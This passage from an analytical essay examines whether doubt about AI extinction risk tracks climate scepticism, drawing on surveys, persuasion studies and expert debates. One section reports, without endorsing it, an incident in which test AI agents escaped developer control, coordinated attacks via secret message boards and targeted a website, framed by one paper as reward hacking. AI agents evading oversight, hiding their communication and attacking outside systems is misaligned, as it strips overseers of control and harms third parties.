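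There is much less evidence from outside the United States on how political identity relates to fear of extinction from AI. In Elsey and Moss's British survey, Reform UK voters named AI more often than other voters did, which resembles the American pattern of August 2025. In both cases, the voters who named AI more often may have done so because they had picks left over.

Party can explain a link between the two attitudes only if it strongly predicts both. In a country where left and right largely agree about climate change, even a strong party dispute over AI would create almost no correlation between attitudes toward the two risks. Surveys in such countries would therefore be a good test of the political account. If people there who dismissed climate change were much more likely than others to dismiss AI risk, party could not be the reason.

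## The view that doubt about AI and doubt about climate change rest on different evidence

A person with no party loyalty and no general tendency to worry could accept that climate change is dangerous and doubt that AI will kill everyone, because the evidence for the two claims is so different. If most people judged each risk by its evidence, their view of one would be a poor predictor of their view of the other.

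### Tested predictions and untested arguments

Physicists have known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, and laboratory experiments can confirm it. Its concentration in the atmosphere has risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialization to more than 420. A standard approximation gives the extra heating, in watts per square metre, as 5.35 × ln(*C*/*C*₀), where *C*₀ is the old concentration and *C* the new one. A rise from 280 to 420 therefore adds about 2.2 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Scientists agree that the extra heat warms the planet, but they are less sure how much clouds, ice and oceans amplify the warming.

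Climate scientists have also made predictions that could have failed. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that more carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Satellites and weather balloons have since recorded the predicted pattern. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues later checked 17 projections of global temperature published from 1970 onwards. Ten agreed with observed temperatures, and 14 did after correcting for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate.

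This evidence has persuaded people who initially doubted it. The American physicist Richard Muller reanalysed the world's temperature records with partial funding from a foundation of the oil billionaire Charles Koch, and concluded in 2012 that humans had caused almost all of the warming.

The argument that AI could cause human extinction concerns systems that companies have yet to build. It usually has several steps: developers build AI far more capable than people, the AI pursues goals they did not intend, they fail to stop it, and it has both the means and a reason to kill everyone. Yampolskiy quotes an objection from Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, that such a scenario would not happen if any one of its steps failed. People who disagree moderately about each step can therefore disagree widely about extinction. Someone who gives each of four steps an 80% chance, assuming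 the earlier ones have happened, should put the whole sequence at 0.8⁴, or 41%. Someone who gives each step 30% should put it at 0.8%, about one-fiftieth of the first figure.

However, the multiplication covers only one route to disaster. Yampolskiy argues that dangerous AI could arise in many ways, and that a sceptic who rules out accidents must still account for people who might deliberately design a malevolent system.

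When evidence is weak, people's conclusions depend mostly on what they believed beforehand. Suppose Carla gives a claim a 1% chance of being true and David gives it 50%. If they then see evidence that is 10,000 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, Carla should move to 99% and David to 99.99%. If the evidence is only three times more likely, Carla should move to 3% and David to 75%, so they still disagree widely even though both have reasoned correctly. The evidence for human-caused warming is like the first case, and the evidence so far for extinction from AI is more like the second.

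The evidence about AI grew in 2026, but people drew different conclusions from it. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face's website. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents used secret message boards they had built to coordinate the attack. He quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, who felt that the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

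*Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) accepts that the attack happened but classifies it as "reward hacking", in which a system performs a task in a way its designers did not intend. The paper holds OpenAI fully responsible because the company had trained the models to persist, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks with too little supervision. Both accounts could be right. Whether the agents had intentions matters much more for deciding whom to blame than for deciding how dangerous they are. The attack is good evidence that AI agents can evade their developers' controls, but weak evidence that later ones could kill everyone.

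The evidence on AI and on climate change also differs less when the question is extinction. Thermometers show that the planet is warming, and research on harvests, heat and floods shows that this is serious. Nobody has measurements showing that warming could kill everyone. That claim also depends on a chain of steps, such as crop failures leading to wars, and wars to a collapse from which nobody recovers. Someone who doubts extinction from AI because it is speculative should doubt extinction from climate change for the same reason.

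### Four combinations of belief

Hattiangadi and five colleagues take climate change seriously but dismiss the risk of extinction from AI. They argue that progress in AI could stall for lack of better hardware and data or new discoveries in cognitive science, and that no one can give a precise plan for building AGI. They also fear that the race to build it will make climate change worse. AI's energy demand could reach 3% of global consumption by 2030, and they expect fossil fuels to meet most of the increase.

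Their reasoning is weakest where they move from calling imminent AGI "highly uncertain" to calling any rational estimate of the risk "vanishingly slim". If nobody knows how to build AGI, nobody can be confident that it is near or that it is far away. They also call climate change an existential risk, but the warming they cite, which could reach 2.8°C by the end of the century, is evidence of grave harm rather than extinction. A more cautious person could hold that climate change is well established and serious, and consider extinction from AI unlikely unless better evidence appears.

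The careers advice organization 80,000 Hours takes both risks seriously but ranks AI higher. In *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, it names AI and catastrophic pandemics as its top two problems. It also lists climate change among the most pressing problems, but thinks it is unlikely to cause human extinction. In *Climate change*, it judges direct extinction from warming to be hundreds of times less likely than extinction from risks such as pandemics. It thinks the main danger is that warming could worsen other crises, such as conflict between great powers.

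According to 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024), the organization ranks problems by where additional work would do the most good, given how the rest of society spends its resources. A neglected problem can therefore rank above one that does more harm, so placing AI above climate change on such a list does not show that its compilers care little about the climate.

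Fewer writers fear AI while dismissing climate change, but the climate-sceptic website Watts Up With That? has published a guest article close to this view. *Why Do Governments Hype the Risk of Climate Change* (2026) argues that national interests push governments beyond the scientific assessments, "on climate towards alarm, on AI towards dismissal". The American policy writer Oren Cass has cited the prospect of superintelligence as a reason not to worry about climate change.

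The best case for worrying more about AI than about climate change is that people will adapt to a warming planet, as they have adapted to floods and heat before, whereas AI may change too fast for anyone to adapt. But this still requires people to take the danger with weaker evidence more seriously than the one with stronger evidence. Even if AI is the larger threat, reducing the harm from climate change would make humanity safer.

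President Trump rejects both risks. RTL Today's *I am the hoax buster* (2026) quotes him calling fear of an AI takeover a hoax "even wilder" than "the Global Warming Scam". A week later, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026), he attributed the AI warnings to "the same people" who had predicted doom before. Watts Up With That? has also published this view of AI, in October's *Much of the AI-will-kill-us-all scare* (2026), which blamed a charitable movement for much of the alarm and called it "crazy" to fund a campaign for global governance of AI. Readers who trusted the site on climate change could have found support there for either view of AI.

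A better argument for doubting both risks is based on past predictions of disaster that failed. In 1968, for example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade, and they did not. Such failures are more informative about smaller disasters, which people survive and can check, than about extinction. Every past prediction of human extinction must have failed, or nobody would be here to count the failures, so the failures don't show whether those predictions were well founded. Ehrlich's mistake about famine also doesn't make temperature measurements less accurate.

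A reasonable person could therefore doubt one risk without doubting the other, but it is less clear that most people form their views by weighing evidence. If they did, Americans would probably agree about the causes of warming, but the parties are still far apart. Few people have studied either climate models or the arguments about AI. However, someone who simply trusts specialists would accept human-caused warming, because the specialists agree, but would get conflicting advice about AI. Trust in experts could leave the two attitudes almost unrelated even among people who had examined no evidence.

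### Are AI sceptics like climate deniers?

Yampolskiy has used the term "AI risk denier" since 2015, and he has serious reasons for the comparison with climate change denial. Tobacco companies assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and oil companies rejected concerns about fossil fuels despite knowing better. AI developers have a similar motive to believe that their products are safe, because their salaries and share options depend on unobstructed progress. He also thinks that delay could do more harm than it has with the climate. He compares a sudden leap to superintelligence with global temperature rising 100 degrees in a week.

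In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute examines how companies might spread doubt about AI risk. He describes the tobacco industry's strategy, pioneered in the 1950s, of spreading falsehoods about the risks of its products to avoid regulation. He thought AI profits could pay for a large campaign of this kind, though at the time he saw only hints of one. Field warns that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic if it delays policy as climate scepticism did, but he adds that undue alarm also does harm, including missed opportunities.

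One objection is that AI sceptics have no consensus to deny comparable to the one on climate change. Baum himself writes that experts often disagree about which claims about superintelligence are false. Yampolskiy defines AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk", and cites agreement among AI safety researchers and open letters with thousands of signatures. Yet he says that most AI researchers are the wrong experts, because knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to make it safe. That distinction is reasonable, but agreement among people who chose to work on AI safety is much weaker evidence than Muller's change of mind about the climate.

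Many specialists also hold views that do not fit the word "denier". In Field's survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

The comparison is also weaker because oil companies played down the danger of their product, whereas the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicized the danger of theirs. Some critics therefore accuse the AI industry of manufacturing alarm instead of doubt. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of geniuses whose creations are dangerous because they are so brilliant. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) objects that presenting AI as a choice between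 apocalypse and redemption distracts from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. This suspicion exists on the right as well as the left. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. He adds that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

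Alexander's evidence makes a marketing plot unlikely, but it does not rule out other attempts by the industry to influence the debate. Baum's 2018 paper *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* points out that companies could express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment. A company could also sincerely fear human extinction and still lobby against a particular law. Other businesses, such as chipmakers and investors, could profit from spreading doubt about AI risk whatever AI developers say.

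Critics can also use the label in place of an argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts that climate change is a serious problem, but Baum notes in his second paper that some observers have likened Pinker's scepticism about superintelligence to politicized climate scepticism. Baum criticizes Pinker more usefully in his other paper. Pinker had written that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build AGI, and Baum replied by citing a survey that had found 45 such projects. Readers could check that reply, and it didn't require guessing at Pinker's motives.

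The debate has since become more personal. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) calls Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable", while Pinker maintains that he has mostly offered reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes a scenario in which an AI releases biological weapons in major cities and sends drones to kill the survivors. His heading for it, "Really? Really?", expresses disbelief, which is not an argument, and neither is an accusation of denial.

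### The charge that both movements are apocalyptic

People who doubt both risks, by contrast, often liken AI safety campaigners to climate activists and both to a religious sect. Dahlgren, who wants both problems solved, points out in *Is AI safety the new climate change?* that both movements fear a point of no return, have their own "doomers" and blame corporations for putting profit first. Others liken only the AI campaigners to a sect, because the story of a superior being who brings either paradise or destruction resembles the Christian end times more than a forecast of rising temperatures does.

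People would use apocalyptic language about a real threat of extinction, since milder language would be inaccurate, but they also use it about imaginary threats. Because the language is about as likely in either case, hearing it should not change Carla's or David's estimates. A story that resembles a familiar prophecy may persuade people too easily, which is a reason to check its evidence more carefully rather than dismiss it unchecked.

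### What a correlation would show about who is right

Suppose a survey found that people who dismissed climate change were much more likely than others to dismiss AI risk. This would not show whether either doubt was justified, because the survey would measure opinions and not the behaviour of AI systems or the atmosphere. Some campaigners would still call it proof that AI sceptics are deniers. But the same correlation would mean that people alarmed about the climate were more likely to be alarmed about AI, and a sceptic such as Toby Young could call that proof that both alarms come from gullibility.

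A more careful argument is that people who reject something as well established as human-caused warming have judged evidence badly at least once, so their doubts about AI deserve less weight. But in the earlier invented survey of 1,000 people, leaving out the 300 who dismiss climate change would reduce the share who dismiss AI risk only from 36% to 30%. Most of the remaining 700 would still know little about AI, though their views on the climate would be sounder.

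Explaining why people hold a belief does not settle whether it is true. *The political psychology of climate denial* (2026) attributes climate denial to factors such as loss aversion, existential anxiety and social identity. These could fully explain why someone rejects climate science, but they are not evidence that the person is wrong. Judging a claim true or false by its origin is known as the genetic fallacy. C. S. Lewis mocked it in 1941 with a story about a husband who says that any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His wife replies that he says so only because he is a man. His claim is true even if she is right about his motives.

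The cause of a belief affects how much other people should rely on it. If an executive would call a product safe whether or not it was, the assurance is not evidence of safety, but the product may still be safe. Likewise, a researcher whose career depends on AI being dangerous can still be right about the danger. In both cases, it makes sense to put less weight on the person's word and examine the product or the argument directly.

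## How people form and change their beliefs about AI extinction

Many people may not have an attitude to extinction from AI before a pollster asks about it, although all four accounts assume that they do. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans had given to the same questions over several years. On one obscure question, about the government's role in housing and electric power, people had switched sides so often that most answers looked random. John Zaller later argued that people seldom have finished opinions. They answer from whichever of their mixed thoughts about a subject come to mind, so the week's news or the previous question can change their answers.

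Random answers would also make any link between attitudes to AI and climate change look weaker. If the true correlation is *r*, the measured correlation will be about *r* × √(*a* × *b*), where *a* and *b* are the reliabilities of the two questions. Reliability runs from 0, when answers are pure noise, to 1, when they reflect people's attitudes exactly. In a hypothetical survey where the climate question has a reliability of 0.9 and the AI question 0.4, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.2 × √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.12.

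Many answers about AI seem tentative. Before the talk, only 17% of Kestin and Soares's Harvard audience were very or completely confident in their estimates, although nearly half said they were experts or had already heard a great deal about the arguments. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 32% of American voters agreed with a statement by the investor Marc Andreessen that called developing AI a moral obligation, 31% disagreed, and more than a third did neither.

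### Concern without priority

People who expect AI to cause human extinction rarely treat AI as a political priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of the registered voters in its mid-2026 poll thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

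Subtracting that quarter from the 27% leaves about 2% of voters who both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two issues. So roughly 7% of voters who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Because of rounding, the 7% could be anything from 4% to 11%, but these voters were at most slightly more likely than others to name AI as a top issue.

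There is a similar gap between worry and priority for climate change. Yale's surveys have found for years that about six in ten Americans are at least somewhat worried about global warming. But when Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 people in January 2026, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, and Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports that it had overtaken climate change, so climate change was among the bottom ten. AI had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. In June 2025, about 10,000 respondents in the United States and four European countries still considered AI a less important problem than climate change, war or unemployment, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*.

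AI's low rank is weak evidence that people hold only a shallow belief in AI extinction. Climate change also ranks low, but few people would infer that Americans have no real opinion about it, since the parties have disagreed about it for more than fifteen years.

Some respondents probably don't mean what they tell pollsters. A commenter on AI Impacts' blog thought the world would look quite different if the median person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. This suspicion is reasonable, but people often carry on as usual despite dangers they believe in, as many smokers do.

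Others may believe in the danger but feel helpless. In the research behind *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, respondents described technological change as something that happens to them. Voters gain nothing by basing their vote on AI if they think no government can control it or see no difference between the parties' policies on it.

Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the threat will seem remote to people until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compares it with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, polls gave little sign of how badly the decision would hurt Republicans. He also points out that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers are already most exposed to AI. Voters may have other reasons for treating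 those two industries differently, and Jain says it is too early to know how the politics of AI will develop.

A single poll could do much to distinguish between these explanations by asking people who think extinction is likely how sure they are, when they expect it, and whether they think anyone could prevent it.

### Talks, articles and stories

Kestin and Soares studied the effect of their own event, a talk in March 2026. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke about the book for 13 minutes to about 180 people. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments as well as drawing out his case, and the audience asked questions at the end. Kestin and Soares compared the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event.

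The mean estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one, so the shift in the median makes the change look larger than it was. The share who strongly agreed with the CAIS statement rose from 73% to 85%.

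People new to the arguments changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event. People who had just learned something surprising might have underestimated how much they had known before, which could explain some of the pattern.

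This audience was also unusual, with a median estimate of 50% before the talk, compared with about 15% in Rethink Priorities' survey of the public. Kestin and Soares add that people who had just heard a warning may have felt some pressure to report a higher figure, even anonymously.

Three other studies also measured people's views before and after they read or watched something about the dangers of AI.

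| Study | Participants | Material | Change |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | A talk and discussion | Mean estimate of extinction or disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 500 | A news article or video | Mean estimate of extinction this century rose from 13.5% to 20.3% |
| Hou and colleagues | 97 | Excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks | More negative view of AI's effect on society; no clear change on loss of control |
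| *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* | 1,794 | A story about harm from AI | Greater concern about AI risks |

Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper summary* describes ten surveys, each with 50 American or Dutch participants. Videos raised estimates more than articles did. After the article or video, 40% of participants moved AI up their list of likely causes of extinction or added it for the first time. Some of them may have listed AI because they had just watched a video about it. The organization campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks, so it had an interest in finding that this works.

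*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether people view AI differently when writers describe it in human terms, such as "thinking". It found little or no immediate effect. A separate test used alarming articles to see whether one reading session could change anyone's mind at all. Afterwards, readers took a more negative view of AI's impact on society and had less faith in safety testing. The result on social impact is more reliable because the researchers asked the same question both times. For safety testing and loss of control, they asked different questions before and after, so a change in the answers could come from the questions rather than the articles.

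*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* tested stories about AI risks on readers in the United States, Britain and Australia. Every story increased concern, but stories about identifiable victims did so more than stories that gave statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Stories about extinction are at a disadvantage because they involve eight billion victims, and the writer would have to choose one to follow.

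All four results lack a comparison with people who answered twice without seeing a warning. Participants could guess what the researchers expected, and answering a question twice can by itself change the answer. Hoes and Gilardi's randomized experiments with headlines provide better evidence that warnings cause a change.

The studies also measured opinions immediately afterwards, so they could not detect whether a seven-point rise in someone's estimate after a video disappeared within a week. Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist, but it did not follow up its own participants.

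### Which warnings persuade people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* also reports a test of which messages about AI would best move people to act, for instance by signing a petition. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, they saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed closely by those about children. Messages about extinction scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

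*From Catastrophic to Concrete* concludes that extinction is not an effective theme for engaging the public, but its test doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Participants always had to call one message the least compelling, so some theme would have come last even if all 18 had been very persuasive. The scores rank the messages and show the distances between them, but not how many people any message would move to act. The test also measured only which message people preferred, and didn't require them to sign anything. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

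The paper gives two further reasons why extinction is a hard subject, besides people's reluctance to think about death. People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI that rapidly improves itself sounds unrealistic. They also pay less attention to dangers that they can't relate to their own experience. The main counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion and policy. The paper's explanation is that the film's viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions of people still remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. This is plausible, but it came after the fact and nobody has tested it.

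A real incident may supply some of the missing experience. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and August, in which participants registered their reactions to a script as they listened. In the first round, warnings from the heads of AI companies persuaded liberals more than conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the new script had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that its overall argument worked with both liberals and conservatives.

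These results deserve caution. Engagious does not name a client or report the number of participants or any percentages. It calls the pro-technology script the "opposition" script, so it was evidently looking for arguments that would win support for regulation. The second script also differed from the first in other ways. It acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it called AI dehumanizing instead of claiming that AI makes people "dumber". Any of these changes could have helped.

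If conservatives did respond more to an incident than to executives, their earlier doubts probably had more to do with the messengers or the lack of evidence than with a refusal to consider the danger. This would fit the view that people judge AI's danger partly on the evidence, though a vivid story could have frightened them even if the evidence was weak.

### Messages about expert agreement

Climate campaigners often tell the public that 97% of climate scientists agree humans are warming the planet. They hope that people who learn this will come to believe it themselves, then worry more and support action. Psychologists call this sequence the gateway belief model.

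Telling people that scientists agree changes their estimates of that agreement much more than it changes their own beliefs or worry. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* compared 3,488 people who read a consensus message with 3,512 who did not. Readers' estimates of scientific agreement were higher by 0.47 standard deviations, so the average reader gave a higher estimate than about 68% of the comparison group. But the message raised people's own belief in climate change by only about 0.1 standard deviations, and worry by about half that. In 2022 Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food and found similar effects of 0.55 on perceived agreement and 0.12 on belief.

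Researchers have also tested messages saying that scientists agree on the benefits of AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which people who read such messages perceived more scientific consensus. This made them more favourable and hopeful about AI and, indirectly, more supportive of AI research. There appears to be no comparable experiment on consensus messages about extinction.

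An honest message about extinction would be hard to write because the experts disagree. In one survey, half of the AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 5% or more, but most thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, so campaigners and their opponents could both quote it truthfully. Climate research offers some evidence on how people react to weaker agreement. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, some participants read that 97% of climate scientists agreed and others that 63% did, and beliefs shifted along with perceived agreement. A message that revealed less agreement than people had assumed could therefore make them doubt more.

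*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a small survey by AI Impacts. It asked people how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed each of them one of eleven texts, and asked again. One text was an argument that experts give extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%. Estimates went down among the people who read it. A commenter on AI Impacts' blog suggested that these people had first given a figure higher than they really believed, then moved toward the experts' number.

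This fits the earlier finding that the public's median estimate is higher than AI researchers'. Someone who has just estimated 15% would find a figure of 5% reassuring. But if AI Impacts divided the 500 people in its main poll evenly, only about 45 read each text, so chance could explain a difference of several points. AI Impacts called the results "very confusing" and did not analyze them carefully.

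Climate scientists also start with more public trust than AI scientists. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys of thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025. Respondents thought less of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because many feared that AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences.

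Distrust of scientists may have opposite effects on attitudes toward climate change and AI. People who distrust climate scientists have a reason to reject their warnings, but people who distrust AI scientists may fear AI more because they think those scientists are building something dangerous. If a general distrust of scientists underlies both attitudes, it would not necessarily lead people to dismiss both risks, and its effects could partly cancel out.

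A consensus message can also change what people think of the experts. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), an experiment with 2,545 Americans, is based on the idea that people learn about climate scientists as well as the climate from such messages. This could matter even more for AI, because people who learn that researchers see a 5% chance of extinction and keep working may decide that the researchers are reckless or don't really believe their estimate.

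### News, fiction and personal use

Some people in the AI industry think campaigners have manufactured the public's fears. In April 2026, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on influencers who spread warnings about AI, and on David Sacks's complaint that campaigners are behind consumers' negative view of it. But in YouGov's polls, fear of AI ending humanity was no more common that month than in April 2023. If influencers had greatly increased this fear by then, something else must have reduced it by about as much. Concern was higher by September, when insiders' warnings were widely reported, but news coverage also follows public interest, so the timing alone can't show whether the coverage raised concern or concern led to the coverage.

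Films and novels gave people an idea of an AI takeover long before chatbots existed. In Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, a 62-year-old Democrat from Florida explained her opposition to AI in war by recalling Hollywood films in which "it never ends well". The Hugging Face story reminded Engagious's participants of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. Some of the Americans who rejected the CAIS statement used the same films as a reason for disbelief. Fiction probably makes an AI takeover easier to imagine, but does not always make it easier to believe. To test whether a film changes beliefs, researchers would have to show it to a random half of a group. Asking who has seen it would not be enough, since people who already find the idea interesting are more likely to watch.

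Regular users of AI usually worry less about it than other people do, but the Quinnipiac University Poll found in March 2026 that Americans were using AI more while their views of it were getting worse. If use reliably reduced worry, views should have improved, unless something else outweighed the effect. The first users may have been enthusiasts who weren't worried to begin with, or many of the newer users may have had little choice, for instance because an employer required it.

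Knowing more about AI doesn't clearly make people more or less afraid of extinction. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 74% of Americans surveyed knew that AI can be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, and 53% had come across such errors themselves. Knowing this might lead someone to conclude that AI is too unreliable to ever take over the world, or that nobody should trust it with anything important. Before the talk, people in the Harvard audience who had heard more about the arguments that AI could cause extinction gave about the same estimates as people who had heard less. But the audience probably left out people who had heard the arguments and found them silly.

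### Testing whether one worry affects the other

No published experiment appears to report whether raising concern about extinction from AI changes concern about climate change, or the reverse. Hoes and Gilardi came close, but their article leaves out participants' ratings of other issues.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect and reduced their support for regulating AI. This supports the idea that environmental concern could make people warier of AI, but the study does not show whether such concern would make them fear extinction.

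A simple experiment could test whether concern about one risk affects concern about the other. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about extinction from AI, about climate change, or about something neutral, then ask everyone to rate their concern about each risk separately. If worry spreads, people who read about AI should become more concerned about climate change. If people have a finite pool of worry, they should become less concerned about it. If they judge each risk on its own evidence, their concern about climate change should stay about the same. Effects on the risk that people hadn't read about would probably be small, and researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.1 standard deviations.
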